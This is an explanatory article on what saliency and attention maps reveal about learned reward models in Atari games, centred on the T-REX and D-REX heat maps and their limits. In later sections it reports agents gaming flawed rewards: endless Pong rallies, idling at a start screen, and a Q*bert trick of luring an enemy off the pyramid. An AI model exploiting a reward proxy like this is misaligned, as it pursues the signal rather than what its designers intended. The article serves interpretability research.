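# What Saliency and Attention Maps Show About Learned Reward Models

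## Reward models, saliency maps and attention

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns a task by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, such as a video game, and after each step it receives a number, the reward, that scores what just happened. Training adjusts the agent's behaviour to make the total reward as large as possible. In an Atari game, the designer can take the reward from the points scored. For many other tasks, nobody knows how to specify the reward, so researchers use a reward model, a neural network that takes in a situation and outputs a reward. It learns to do this from data such as people's judgements of which behaviour was better.

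The reward model determines what the agent aims for, so a flaw in the model can affect everything the agent does. Researchers can't find the flaw by reading the network's many thousands of unlabelled numbers, so they use saliency maps, which are heat maps showing how strongly each part of the input affects the network's output. Most of this work uses Atari 2600 games and gridworlds (small worlds made of grid squares), where researchers can check the model against the true reward, which is the reward the task actually gives.

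### Reward, policy and value

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that should clean a table or scramble an egg. Its reward would have to be a function of its sensor readings, but it is unclear which one. A designer could use a rough substitute, but the agent may then score very well on it without doing what anybody wanted. People can usually recognise a clean table, though, and their judgements are enough to fit a reward model.

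A reward model can learn to rely on a shortcut feature, which predicts reward in the training data but is not what the task rewards. Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020), in *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, describe a system that learns a reward for driving by observing a human driver. An indicator on the dashboard lights up whenever the driver brakes, and the reward model learns to give positive reward for braking when the indicator is on, even though the light plays no part in why the driver brakes. The model's accuracy on ordinary driving would not expose this mistake, because the light and good reasons for braking occur together there.

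Two other quantities are easy to mix up with the reward. A policy is the rule by which the agent picks actions; it takes in an observation and outputs an action, or a probability for each action. Christiano and colleagues use separate networks for the policy and the reward. A value estimate is a prediction of all the reward still to come if the agent goes on following its policy $\pi$ from situation $s$:

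$$V^\pi(s) = \mathbf{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r_t\right]$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

The game Breakout illustrates the difference between reward, value and policy. The player moves a paddle to bounce a ball into a wall of bricks, and each brick hit earns points. *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (Greydanus, Koul and colleagues, 2018) describes how strong agents aim at one spot in the wall until the ball breaks through, after which it bounces between the ceiling and the top of the bricks and scores quickly. When the ball is on its way to a nearly finished tunnel, the true reward on that frame is 0 because no brick has been removed yet, the value is high, and the policy outputs a paddle movement. A map of each network could reasonably highlight something different. The value map would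 also change if the agent switched to a policy that never tunnels, whereas the reward for hitting a brick would stay the same.

### Two ways to train a reward model

The simpler method is regression on true rewards. The researcher records play along with the true reward for every transition (the step from a situation $s$ through an action $a$ to the next situation $s'$), then trains the network to predict these rewards. Michaud and colleagues did this with play from an expert policy. Nobody would need such a model in practice, since the true reward is already available, but it is useful as a test case. Regression should give a more faithful copy of the reward than training on noisy and often biased human data, so if the copy is still strange, noisy labels are not the cause.

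The other route needs only comparisons. Christiano and colleagues showed people pairs of video clips, each one to two seconds long, and asked which was better. Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019), in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, started from a small set of complete demonstrations ranked from worst to best and cut pairs of shorter clips out of them; they call their method T-REX. Both groups turn the comparisons into a reward with the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model from 1952 for scoring items from pairwise preferences. If $\hat r(s)$ is the predicted reward for situation $s$, the predicted probability that clip $B$ beats clip $A$ is

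$$P(B \succ A) = \frac{\exp \sum_{s \in B} \hat r(s)}{\exp \sum_{s \in A} \hat r(s) + \exp \sum_{s \in B} \hat r(s)}$$

and training minimises the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{A \prec B} \log P(B \succ A)$$

where the sum runs over all pairs in which $B$ has the better label. Suppose the predicted rewards add up to 3 over the better clip and 1 over the worse one. Then $P$ is about 0.88 and the pair adds about 0.13 to the loss. With the two totals swapped, $P$ falls to 0.12 and the loss for the pair rises to about 2.13, so training pushes the totals apart in the right direction. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' points gives the chance that one beats the other. They also assume that a person answers at random 10% of the time, because people make mistakes even when one clip is far better. The formula remains in use: *Test-driven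 Reinforcement Learning in Continuous Control* (2025) gives the same probability and the same loss.

Comparisons constrain the reward much less than regression does. If both clips have the same length, adding a constant to every predicted reward changes nothing, because the constant cancels in the fraction. More important for reading maps, the loss depends only on each clip's total reward, so it does not determine which frames should get the credit. A Breakout model that gave a little reward on every frame with few bricks left could rank games quite well, even though the game awards points only when a brick is hit. For most of their games, Brown and colleagues deliberately start the clip from the better demonstration no earlier than the clip from the worse one, which they say encourages rewards that rise as the game progresses. A researcher can therefore compare a regression model's output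 on a single frame with the points scored on that frame, but there are no correct per-frame values for a ranking model.

### Gradient saliency and occlusion maps

Gradient saliency measures how much the predicted reward would change if a pixel became very slightly brighter. This is the derivative of the predicted reward with respect to that pixel, $\partial \hat r / \partial x_i$. Backpropagation, which training already uses to work out how each parameter affects the error, gives this derivative for every pixel of an observation when it is carried all the way down to the input. The map then colours each pixel by the absolute value of its derivative. In the Atari work of Michaud and colleagues, an observation is a stack of four consecutive greyscale frames of 84 by 84 pixels, so a gradient map of one observation would hold 28,224 derivatives.

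A derivative describes only the effect of tiny changes, so a gradient map can mislead. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) gives the example of a function that rises from 0 to 1 as its input grows and then levels off. On the flat part the derivative is zero, so the map shows nothing, even though removing the input would return the output to 0. Greydanus and colleagues say gradient maps of Atari agents are generally poor and hard to read because changing the pixels along the gradient tends to lead away from realistic game screens.

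An occlusion map replaces the tiny change with a larger, local one. Hide a region of the picture, run the network again, record how much the output moved, and repeat for the next region. The difficulty lies in hiding something without adding something else. A grey square brings in new edges and a new colour, and Greydanus and colleagues remark that it might make an image classifier more confident that it has been given an elephant. Their own method blurs instead:

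1. Make a blurred copy $A$ of the whole frame $I$, with a Gaussian blur of width $\sigma = 3$.
2. Choose a location $(i,j)$ and build a mask $M$ around it, a soft round spot that is strongest at the centre and fades outwards (a two-dimensional Gaussian with variance 25, so a standard deviation of 5 pixels).
3. Mix the sharp and the blurred frame, so that only the area under the spot goes out of focus: $\Phi(I,i,j) = I \odot (1 - M) + A \odot M$, where $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel.
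4. Run the network on both versions and take half the squared difference of the outputs. For a value network this is $S(i,j) = \frac{1}{2}\left(V(I) - V(\Phi)\right)^2$.
5. Repeat at every fifth pixel in each direction, then enlarge the resulting coarse map and lay it over the game screen.

A step of 5 pixels saves computing time by cutting the number of altered images from 6,400 to about 256 for each of the paper's 80 by 80 frames.

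Greydanus and colleagues mapped policies and value estimates, not rewards. Michaud and colleagues applied the same blur to reward models and recorded the change in predicted reward. They used it for Atari, where the important objects span many pixels, and kept gradient saliency for gridworlds, where a single pixel can be the goal. They also tried several more elaborate methods, but these performed poorly on their reward models. One was integrated gradients, which *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* proposes as a remedy for flat functions. Blurring the ball in Pong spreads out its pixels, so the network loses information about exactly where the ball is. A model that only needed to detect that a ball was present might barely react.

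### How a map loses the sign

Both kinds of map usually discard the direction of the change, and for a reward model this matters a great deal. Take a toy model whose output is

$$\hat r = 2 \times \text{ball} - 1 \times \text{enemy}$$

where each word stands for 1 if the object is on the screen and 0 if it is not. With both present the output is 1. Now mask each object in turn, removing it completely:

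| Masked object | New output | Change | Absolute change | Half the squared change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball | −1 | −2 | 2 | 2 |
| Enemy | 2 | +1 | 1 | 0.5 |

A map of absolute changes gives the ball a brightness of 2 and the enemy a brightness of 1. A viewer would correctly conclude that the model responds to both, and more strongly to the ball, but could not tell from the map that the enemy lowers the score. A model that computed $2 \times \text{ball} + 1 \times \text{enemy}$ would produce the same map, and an agent trained on it would gain by keeping enemies around. Squaring the change, as in the blur method, also hides the sign, and it exaggerates the contrast by making the ball four times as bright as the enemy instead of twice.

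This loss of sign is well known for gradient maps. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) leaves them out of its comparison of methods because the absolute value makes it impossible to distinguish positive evidence from negative. However, *SmoothGrad* (2017) reports that absolute values gave clearer pictures on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. It suggests that the sign partly reflects lighting, since a white ball on a dark background has a positive gradient and a dark ball on a bright background has a negative one. This argument is weaker for occlusion. If masking removes an object completely, the signed change in reward shows whether the object raised or lowered it, and a researcher could print that change in two colours without extra computation.

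### Attention weights are something else

Some networks contain an attention mechanism, which computes a weight $a_i$ for each region $i$ of the picture and passes on the weighted sum $\sum_i a_i v_i$, where $v_i$ is the network's internal description of that region. Because the network computes these weights while producing its output, a researcher can display them directly, as *Free-Lunch Saliency via Attention in Atari Agents* (2019) does for game-playing agents. Gradient and occlusion maps need no attention mechanism. They come from testing a finished network, and they measure how parts of the picture affect the output. An attention weight alone does not measure this effect, because later layers may make little use of a region with a large weight.

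Papers use "attention map" for both saliency maps and maps of attention weights, so only a paper's methods section can establish which kind it contains. The T-REX paper presents attention maps of its reward models, but those networks are plain convolutional ones without attention weights. Brown and colleagues made the maps by occlusion, covering patches of 3 by 3 pixels with the game's background colour and adding up the absolute changes in predicted reward. They credit the method to Greydanus and colleagues, who blurred parts of the image instead. Saulières (2026), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, notes that saliency maps are also called attention maps and attention masks. Of the 32 works on saliency maps that the survey classifies by method, 15 use attention mechanisms, 10 perturb the image and 7 use gradients.

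### Why inspect the reward instead of the policy

Nearly all of this research concerns agents. The survey by Saulières groups methods by whether they explain a policy, a sequence of events or a single action, and has no category for reward functions. Michaud and colleagues believed they were the first to apply interpretability methods for neural networks to reward functions, although the T-REX maps had appeared in an appendix a year earlier.

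Michaud and colleagues' main argument for examining the reward rather than the policy is that goals may be simpler than the means of reaching them. They use an example from Eliezer Yudkowsky: when a friend drives you to the airport through an unfamiliar city, you cannot predict a single turn, but you can predict where the car will end up. Similarly, "a brick breaks" is a short description of what earns reward in Breakout, while the tunnelling strategy that exploits it takes much longer to describe. They grant that human goals are too complicated to write out by hand. But they expect that complexity to stay constant or grow slowly, while policies get more intricate as agents become more capable. The advantage of examining the reward should therefore increase.

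They also give a practical reason for inspecting a reward model directly. The usual way to judge a reward model is to train an agent on it and watch the agent. If the agent fails, the reward may be wrong or the policy training may have failed, and the agent's behavior often doesn't show which. Inspecting the reward directly avoids this ambiguity and can be done before anyone trains or deploys an agent.

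The argument seems right about goals, but it applies only partly to reward models. A reward model is a network fitted to data about a goal, and what it computes may be more complicated than the goal itself. In the dashboard light example, the driver's reason for braking may be easy to state, but the model has picked up something else. Michaud and colleagues also acknowledge that an agent can optimise a good reward badly, so inspecting the reward does not replace inspecting the policy.

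### What to ask of a map

A bright patch on a reward model's heat map may fall on something a person can name, such as a ball, an enemy or a score display. When it doesn't, a researcher can learn very little from the map.

A saliency map is faithful if it reflects what the network actually computes. A highlighted patch over the ball is consistent with many different calculations, and *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (2019) describes claims about what an agent's network has learned as hypotheses, inferred from the map and the agent's behaviour. Michaud and colleagues take a similar approach to reward models, using maps to suggest hypotheses and then testing them with counterfactual inputs, which are images altered on purpose, for example by deleting the object that the model supposedly depends on.

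The map does not show whether an agent trained on the reward would do what people want. A faithful map can show that the model responds to the ball even if the model rewards the agent for losing it.

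## What eight Atari reward models respond to

Brown and colleagues published heat maps of their T-REX reward models for eight Atari games. In Beam Rider and Space Invaders the player shoots at enemy ships or aliens, and in Seaquest a submarine shoots enemies and collects divers. Breakout and Pong are paddle-and-ball games. Enduro is a car race. In Hero the player moves through a maze, blowing up walls, rescuing people and destroying enemies. In Q\*bert a character hops around a pyramid of tiles drawn as stairs, changing the colour of each tile it lands on.

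Most of the maps highlight things a player would recognise, such as enemies, bricks or the ball. The researchers could not interpret the Q\*bert maps and could only partly interpret those for Hero. How much these results mean depends on how they trained the models and drew the maps.

### Training and masking

Brown and colleagues used software agents to generate the demonstrations. For each game, they trained an agent on the true reward with PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm), saved copies of it during training, and recorded 12 complete games played by these copies. They saved a copy every 50 training updates for most games, but every 5 for Seaquest because PPO learned it so quickly. For Enduro, they started saving at update 3,100 because the agent had scored nothing for the first 3,000.

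They then ranked the 12 recordings by true score. This gave only 66 pairs, so they cut 6,000 pairs of clips from the recordings, each clip 50 to 100 observations long, and labelled each pair by which recording ranked higher. The ranking of whole games was exact, but the clip labels were noisy because a high-scoring game can contain a low-scoring stretch. Short clips did not work at all for Enduro, so for that game they used 2,000 pairs of nearly complete games, keeping only every third to sixth frame.

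The small network took in a stack of four frames and passed them through four convolutional layers, which slide small filters across the picture (16 filters per layer, from 7 by 7 down to 3 by 3 pixels). A layer of 64 units followed, and then a single output, the predicted reward. The network had no memory, so its prediction could depend only on what those four frames showed.

Before training, the authors masked the score and the number of lives in every game. They did not want a network that only looked at the score and recognised, for instance, how many digits it had. In four games they masked more:

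- in Beam Rider, the sector number and the count of enemy ships left
- in Enduro, the bottom half of the dashboard, which shows the car's position in the race
- in Seaquest, the number of divers found and the oxygen meter
- in Hero, the power level and the inventory

Masking the score is a sensible precaution because the score separates good play from bad almost perfectly, so a model could rank clips well from the score alone. Michaud and colleagues later found a Seaquest model doing this when they left the score visible. But masking also limits what the maps can show. Once the score is hidden, they can't show whether a model would have relied on it. Masking also works only if the researcher already knows where such giveaways are on the screen.

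In several of these games, the playing field also shows signs of the score, and no mask covers them. In Breakout, the number of missing bricks rises with the score. So do the numbers of missing aliens in Space Invaders and recoloured tiles in Q\*bert, at least until the next level begins. A network could use these changes to rank clips, much as it could use the score digits. Learning to use the changes would be better than learning to read the score, since an agent can only remove bricks by hitting them.

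### Drawing the maps

The T-REX maps are occlusion maps made with a patch of 3 by 3 pixels in the game's default background colour. The patch moves one pixel at a time over the whole of each of the four frames, and each pixel gets the sum of the absolute changes in predicted reward from all the patches that covered it. If $x$ is the original observation and $x_m$ is the same observation with patch $m$ in place, the brightness of pixel $p$ is

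$$S(p) = \sum_{m \ni p} \left|\hat r(x) - \hat r(x_m)\right|$$

where the sum runs over the patches $m$ that contain $p$. With frames of 84 by 84 pixels there are 82 × 82 = 6,724 patch positions per frame, so a full set of four maps takes almost 27,000 runs of the network. Away from the edges, nine patches cover each pixel. Suppose that hiding one particular pixel changed the reward by 1 and nothing else mattered. That pixel would collect 9, its direct neighbours 6 and its diagonal neighbours 4, and the map would show a soft blob five pixels across. The maps are therefore a little blurrier than the 3 by 3 patch suggests.

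Compared with the blur method of Greydanus and colleagues, this procedure moves in finer steps, does not square the changes, and alters all four frames instead of only the current one. The most important difference is that it uses a black patch instead of a blur, so its effect depends on the background colour. On a plain black background, the patch removes a ball completely, which is arguably better than blurring it. But on a brick or a tile, it leaves a black square with sharp edges, which blurring avoids.

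The patch changes nothing where the screen already shows the background colour, so the map is blank there and cannot show a response to something's absence. For example, a model's reward might be minus the number of aliens on a black screen, and the patch might be big enough to hide one alien. With ten aliens, the output is −10, and hiding any one of them raises it to −9, so all ten light up equally. With no aliens left, the output is 0, its maximum, and no patch changes it, so the map is blank even though the output depends only on the number of aliens.

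Covering one frame at a time can also make the map understate how much a brick matters. The patch hides the brick in one frame but leaves it in the other three, so the network receives a flickering brick instead of a missing one. The map will understate the brick's importance if the network can get the same information from those other frames.

For each game, the paper shows maps for only two observations, those with the highest and lowest predicted reward in a set of recorded playthroughs. The set included playthroughs better than any demonstration.

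### Reading the maps

The table gives the authors' own descriptions in shortened form.

| Game | Highest predicted reward | Lowest predicted reward | Bright areas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | The player's shot destroys an enemy ship | An enemy shot destroys the player's ship | Enemy ships and the shot |
| Breakout | Many bricks gone, ball about to hit another | All bricks in place | Highest: remaining bricks, with some ball and paddle. Lowest: bottom rows of bricks |
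| Enduro | The player's car passes another | The player's car falls behind | Player's car, other cars, odometer; in the highest also the sides of the road |
| Hero | Hard to interpret | A bomb kills the player's character and leaves the wall standing | Highest: character and shape of the maze. Lowest: character, explosion and wall |
| Pong | No description | No description | Mainly the ball, with some paddle |
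| Q\*bert | A scene from the second level | Hard to interpret | Tiles, with no meaning the authors could assign |
| Seaquest | Submarine with no threat close by | An enemy about to hit the submarine | Nearby enemies and the submarine |
| Space Invaders | All aliens gone, barriers intact | Start of a game, all aliens alive | Highest: barriers. Lowest: aliens and barriers |

Beam Rider and Seaquest are the easiest to interpret. The highest and lowest outputs come at recognisably good and bad moments, and the bright areas of the maps are what a person would point at to explain why. The Seaquest model's output still differs from the true reward. The game awards points and deducts nothing when an enemy hits the submarine. A collision matters only because it ends the chance to score later, so a low output just before one is more like a value estimate than a reward.

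For Breakout, the paper concludes that the network puts most of its weight on the remaining bricks. The background and the gaps left by missing bricks are both black, so the patch could not have produced a response in the gaps. This makes it hard to tell from the maps whether a model rewards missing bricks or responds to the bricks still standing. It would help to know the sign of the change, which the maps leave out, because hiding a brick should usually raise the predicted reward if the model rewards progress through the wall.

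The distinction could matter to an agent because Breakout puts up a new wall when the player clears the last brick. If a model gives more reward when fewer bricks remain, its reward drops just as the player finishes the level. Michaud and colleagues trained their Breakout model by regression on true rewards and found it most sensitive to the ball. That fits the difference in training, since only regression ties the model's output to the frames where the player scores. But the two groups also hid parts of the image in different ways, so the training method may not fully explain the different results.

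The same problem is more obvious in Space Invaders. The top-rated observation shows an empty sky, which no demonstration had contained, and the map is bright over the barriers that shelter the player's ship. Intact barriers alone don't explain the high rating, because the barriers are also intact in the lowest-rated observation, the very start of a game. The two scenes differ mainly in the aliens, which the map of the top-rated scene cannot highlight because none are left.

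According to the paper, this map also does not respond to the position of the player's ship. This need not be a fault, since the game gives points for shooting aliens, not for where the ship is. In the lowest-rated scene, however, the aliens and the barrier nearest the ship are brighter than the others. The ship's position may affect how the model weighs its surroundings, or that part of the screen may be bright wherever the ship is. Moving the ship in the image and redrawing the map would show which explanation is right.

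The Enduro maps are the most useful of the set because they reveal a possible problem with the masking. The mask covered the bottom half of the dashboard, which hid the race position but left the odometer visible, and both maps are bright at the odometer. Because its reading goes up as the car advances, it could give the network much of the information that the mask was meant to remove. Brown and colleagues list the odometer among the bright areas without comment. To find out how much the model depends on it, someone could cover the reading throughout a recorded game and compare the predicted rewards, or mask the full dashboard and retrain.

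In Hero, the lowest-rated scene can be read as a bomb killing the wrong target. Most of that reading comes from the frames. The map highlights the character, the explosion and the wall, and it would look the same if the model disliked all explosions, including those that open a path. The frames of the highest-rated scene suggest no story, so the paper could only list the bright areas.

### Maps from automatically ranked play

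A second set of maps came from D-REX, a method that does not need rankings by score. Brown, Goo and Niekum (2019) describe it in *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*. For each Atari game, they trained a policy to copy 10 unranked demonstrations. They then made the policy choose a random action 2%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the time and recorded 20 games at each noise level. D-REX assumes that more randomness means worse play, so it ranks the recordings by noise level.

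The rest of D-REX's setup was close to T-REX's. It used the same masks, and its network differed only in having 32 filters instead of 16 in the first layer. D-REX also slid a 3 by 3 patch over the highest- and lowest-rated observations, taken from 15 held-out recordings per game. It covers seven games, which are all the T-REX games except Hero.

The maps are again bright over the remaining bricks in Breakout, over ships and missiles in Beam Rider, and over the submarine and nearby enemies in Seaquest. The lowest-rated Seaquest observation comes one frame before a shark destroys the submarine. In the D-REX paper, Brown and colleagues call this a shaped reward, meaning one that gives the agent a signal before the real gain or loss, and credit it with helping the agent play better than the demonstrator.

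In Space Invaders, the top-rated D-REX observation still has some aliens, and its map is bright over both the aliens and the barriers. This supports the idea that the T-REX map showed no aliens because the scene had none. The player's ship is again less prominent.

The Q\*bert maps highlight the tiles, and the paper again could not explain what they meant. The Pong maps highlight the ball and paddles, but also some artefacts outside the playing field, which the paper doesn't explain. Nothing outside the field affects the game, so these spots are either a quirk of the mapping or something in the border that the network used to rank clips, which would be a shortcut feature. Cropping the border and checking whether the predicted rewards change would distinguish the two.

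In the D-REX map of the lowest-rated Enduro observation, the player's car is bright, and so is a part of the dashboard that the D-REX paper calls the speedometer. Both papers used the same masks, so this may be the reading that the T-REX paper calls an odometer. The highest-rated observation shows the car entering a new section of the track, which the D-REX paper identifies by a change in lighting. A ranking model could plausibly use lighting as a sign of progress, but a patch map is badly suited to detecting this, because the patch covers only 9 of 7,056 pixels, about 0.13% of a frame, and hardly changes the overall brightness.

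The agreement between the two sets shows that the main readings do not depend on ranking games by their true score. It is weaker evidence that the readings are right, because three of the same authors worked on both sets, with the same masks and nearly the same network, loss and mapping procedure. Any distortion from the patch would therefore appear in both.

### Are these the relevant features?

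Brown and colleagues conclude from the T-REX maps that their networks seem to be learning relevant features of the reward function. The D-REX paper goes further and takes its maps as evidence of meaningful features that are "highly correlated with the ground truth reward". A heat map can't establish that correlation, because it shows only how the predicted reward for one observation changes when patches are masked, without using the true reward. Measuring the correlation would have required tracking a feature, such as the distance to the nearest enemy, across many observations and comparing it with the points scored.

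A sensible map is less surprising when the screen has few places for a response to appear. A Pong screen without its score contains a ball, two paddles, some border and a lot of empty court, where the patch has no effect. Almost any network that reacts to its input would therefore give a map that is bright over the ball or the paddles. Hero and Q\*bert are a harder test because their screens are busier, and the researchers had trouble reading the maps for those games.

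How bright a feature is on a saliency map is also a poor guide to whether it is tied to reward. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) covers agents rather than reward models, but it reports that agents that learned a version of Pong with a second ball kept attending to that ball even though it had no connection to the reward.

The choice of observations is another limitation. The T-REX conclusion rests on 16 observations and the D-REX one on 14, all of them the highest- or lowest-scoring for their game. Starting with these extremes is sensible, since an absurd top-scoring observation would be an immediate warning, but an agent spends most of its time between them. The D-REX paper reports that early versions of its reward often gave a small positive amount just for staying alive, and some agents sat at the start screen and collected it indefinitely.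 This problem was found when training agents, and was fixed by adding four recordings of a player doing nothing, ranked below everything else. Maps of the extremes would not have included the start screen, because its small reward made it neither the highest- nor the lowest-scoring observation.

The extremes may also be where differences in the output matter least to the agent. The predicted reward goes through a sigmoid, an S-shaped function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, before it reaches PPO. Raising the raw output from 0 to 1 raises the agent's reward from 0.50 to 0.73, but raising it from 4 to 5 raises the reward only from 0.982 to 0.993. If the maps use the raw output, as the description suggests, a bright area on a top-rated observation could correspond to a tiny change in the agent's reward. How serious this is depends on how large the raw outputs were.

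Later work gives some reason to think that T-REX networks were missing useful parts of the screen. Saran, Short and colleagues (2020), in *Efficiently Guiding Imitation Learning Agents with Human Gaze*, added a second term to the T-REX loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = (1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{ranking}} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{gaze}}$$

The gaze term penalises the network when its last convolutional layer is weakly active in places where a person playing the game would look. It adds no penalty for activity elsewhere. It is meant to keep the network from missing areas that are visually plain but critical, such as the ball. Adding the term reportedly improved T-REX by an average of 390% over 20 Atari games. A few games with very low starting scores can account for much of such an average, and a better score does not prove that the network had overlooked the ball. Still, if the original networks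 had already picked out everything relevant, it is hard to see why pointing them to where people look would help so much.

The same paper offers a way to measure relevance. Saran and colleagues compared heat maps of PPO agents with maps of predicted human gaze on 100 images per game, using a measure on which lower numbers mean that the agent's map covers more of what people look at. For Breakout gaze, the Breakout agent's maps scored 2.09, and maps from agents for five other games scored between 3.80 and 11.13. This control is lenient because maps from other games have the wrong layout. Maps from other moments of the same game would be a stricter control. Still, even a lenient control gives readers a baseline, which the T-REX and D-REX maps lack. Agreement with human gaze would not make a map faithful to the model, however.

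### When the reward depends on a pattern

The Q\*bert maps may be hard to interpret because of the game more than the model. In Seaquest a single object, the shark, can explain a low reward, but in Q\*bert the reward depends on which tiles have changed colour. No single tile shows that, so a good reward model might produce a map that is bright over many tiles.

A toy example with three tiles shows what such maps could look like. One model counts the blue tiles. Another gives a reward of 1 if all three tiles are blue and 0 otherwise. Each map records the absolute change in the model's output from switching one tile at a time to the other colour, rather than covering it with the background colour.

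| Tiles | Counting model: output | Counting model: map | All-or-nothing model: output | All-or-nothing model: map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue, blue, blue | 3 | 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 1, 1, 1 |
| Blue, blue, yellow | 2 | 1, 1, 1 | 0 | 0, 0, 1 |
| Blue, yellow, yellow | 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

The two models produce identical maps on the finished board but different maps when one tile is missing. When two are missing, the all-or-nothing model's map is blank, even though its rule has not changed. Nobody could recover either rule from one map, but someone who had the maps for a whole sequence of boards, and knew to look for a count or a completed set, could do it quite easily.

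The T-REX patch makes this harder because it replaces part of a tile with background instead of switching the tile from one colour to the other. The network probably doesn't receive colours either. *Atari Wrappers*, a page in the documentation of the reinforcement learning library Stable-Baselines3, lists conversion to greyscale and to 84 by 84 pixels among the usual preparation steps for Atari. Brown and colleagues used a different library, OpenAI Baselines, but they describe a stack of four frames as 4 by 84 by 84 numbers, which fits one brightness value per pixel. Yellow and blue tiles would then differ only in how light they are, and a background patch may be much closer to one of them than to the other. In that case, some tiles would look brighter on the map only because the patch changed them more.

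The T-REX reward model for Q\*bert may be responding to the second level's colours rather than to which tiles the player has changed. Its top-rated observation comes from the second level, where the tiles turn from yellow to blue. Only a player who has finished the first level gets there, so a model could rank games well from those colours alone. Each patch would then remove only a little of the evidence, and the map would show a diffuse glow over the stairs. Repainting a first-level board in second-level colours would test this. If the predicted reward jumped, the model would be responding to the level. If it rose in steps as single tiles changed from the starting colour to the target colour, the model would be tracking the player's progress, and a list of those steps, with their signs, would be easier to read than any of the published Q\*bert maps.

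## Comparing the maps with how well the agents played

Reward models are used to train agents, so a map is most useful if it gives some idea of how that training will turn out. The T-REX paper provides data to check this. For the eight reward models it maps, it also reports how well the predicted rewards matched the true score and how well an agent played after training on them.

The researchers added up the predicted rewards over whole recorded games, including some better than any demonstration, and plotted the totals against the true scores. If the predicted totals keep rising with the score in games better than the demonstrations, the model extrapolates well, and an agent that earns more predicted reward should also score higher. The researchers rescaled the predicted totals to the range of the true scores, so the plots show whether a model orders games correctly but not how large its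 rewards are.

The researchers trained PPO agents on each reward model for 50 million frames, three times per game from different random starting points. They then had each trained agent play 30 games and reported the best of the three averages. The map ratings in the table condense the researchers' own descriptions.

| Game | Readability of the maps | Predicted returns track true returns | Best demonstration | T-REX agent |
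|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | Clear | Yes | 1,332 | 3,335.7 |
| Breakout | Clear | Yes | 32 | 221.3 |
| Enduro | Clear | Yes | 84 | 586.8 |
| Seaquest | Clear | Yes | 600 | 747.3 |
| Space Invaders | Clear | Yes | 600 | 1,032.5 |
| Pong | Clear | Weakly | −6 | −2.0 |
| Hero | Partly readable | Weakly | 13,235 | 0 |
| Q\*bert | Unreadable | Weakly | 800 | 32,345.8 |

Readable maps and good extrapolation go together in seven of the eight games, with Pong as the exception. This is encouraging, but eight games are very few. If the two were unrelated, Hero and Q\*bert would still both be among the three poor extrapolators about 11% of the time (3 in 28). The two may also share a cause, since a complicated game is harder both for a network to learn and for a person to interpret. The people who interpreted the maps had also trained the agents, so they may have known which rewards worked.

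The agents' scores fit the maps less well. The agents beat the best demonstration in every game except Hero. They beat it by far the most in Q\*bert, where nobody could interpret the maps.

### Pong and Hero

A Pong score is the player's points minus the opponent's, and the game ends when one side reaches 21. The agent's average of −2.0 beat the best demonstration, but it still scored two fewer points per game than its opponent. Brown and colleagues found that the reward model had overfitted to the weak demonstrations and gave higher rewards to longer games without a clear win or loss.

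The demonstrations suggest how this could happen. All twelve were losses, the best ending at −6. A 21–0 loss lasts 21 points and a 21–15 loss lasts 36, so better losing games tend to be longer. This pattern doesn't hold for strong players, because a 21–0 win also lasts only 21 points.

Both clips in a training pair were equally long, so the model could not have compared the lengths directly. But it could have learned to give a rally in progress more reward than the moments after a lost point. In the D-REX paper, Brown and colleagues report that their Pong model gives its lowest reward when the ball comes back into play after the opponent has scored. An agent can avoid such moments by keeping the rally going, even if it never wins the point.

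The Pong map is bright over the ball and fainter over the paddles. A reward for winning points would produce this map, and so would a reward for endless rallies, because both depend on where the ball and paddles are. The map may well be faithful, but it doesn't show which positions the model rewards.

In Hero, the map of the bomb accident highlights the character and makes sense to a person, but the agent scored 0, while the best demonstration scored 13,235. The T-REX paper attributes this to poor extrapolation and the complexity of the game. The training algorithm is a less likely cause, because the demonstrations came from PPO agents trained on the true score, so PPO could learn Hero when it had a good reward. Even a method that only tried to copy the demonstrations scored 2,167.

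T-REX had similar trouble with two other maze games, for which the researchers used recordings of novice human players. Its agent scored 0 in Montezuma's Revenge, compared with 2,600 in the best human recording, and 550.7 in Ms Pacman, compared with 1,360. In all three games, the player must find a way through a maze while balancing several objectives.

A map of one bomb accident does little to explain the Hero agent's score of 0. The reward model could penalise the accident correctly and still give no useful reward for moving on to the next part of the maze. An agent might then earn the most predicted reward by hardly acting, which would explain the score, although the paper does not describe what the Hero agent did. Watching a few of its games would be a faster way to find out than drawing more maps.

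### Q\*bert and the Coily trick

A Q\*bert player starts with three lives and loses one by touching a purple enemy (*Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning*, 2021). One of the enemies, Coily, chases the player. When Brown and colleagues looked at how their agent had reached 32,345.8 points, they found that it had learned to score repeatedly by getting Coily to jump off the edge of the pyramid, a trick that none of the demonstrations contained.

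*Back to Basics* (Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter, 2018) describes a similar trick in more detail. The researchers trained agents with evolution strategies, which make many random changes to a policy's parameters and move towards the changes that score best. One of their Q\*bert agents collects some points and then stops trying to finish the level. It waits until the enemy is next to it, then jumps off the pyramid, and the enemy follows. The agent loses a life, but killing the enemy earns enough points for a new one, so the agent can keep repeating the cycle. The T-REX paper does not say whether its own agent gives up lives this way.

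The agent in *Back to Basics* learned from the true score, so the trick earns real points under the game's own rules. The T-REX agent could therefore have found it even if the learned reward matched the true score. But the trick has little to do with what a person would call good Q\*bert play, and it doesn't show that the reward model can distinguish good play from bad. The extrapolation plot tests this more directly and suggests that the model can't do so reliably.

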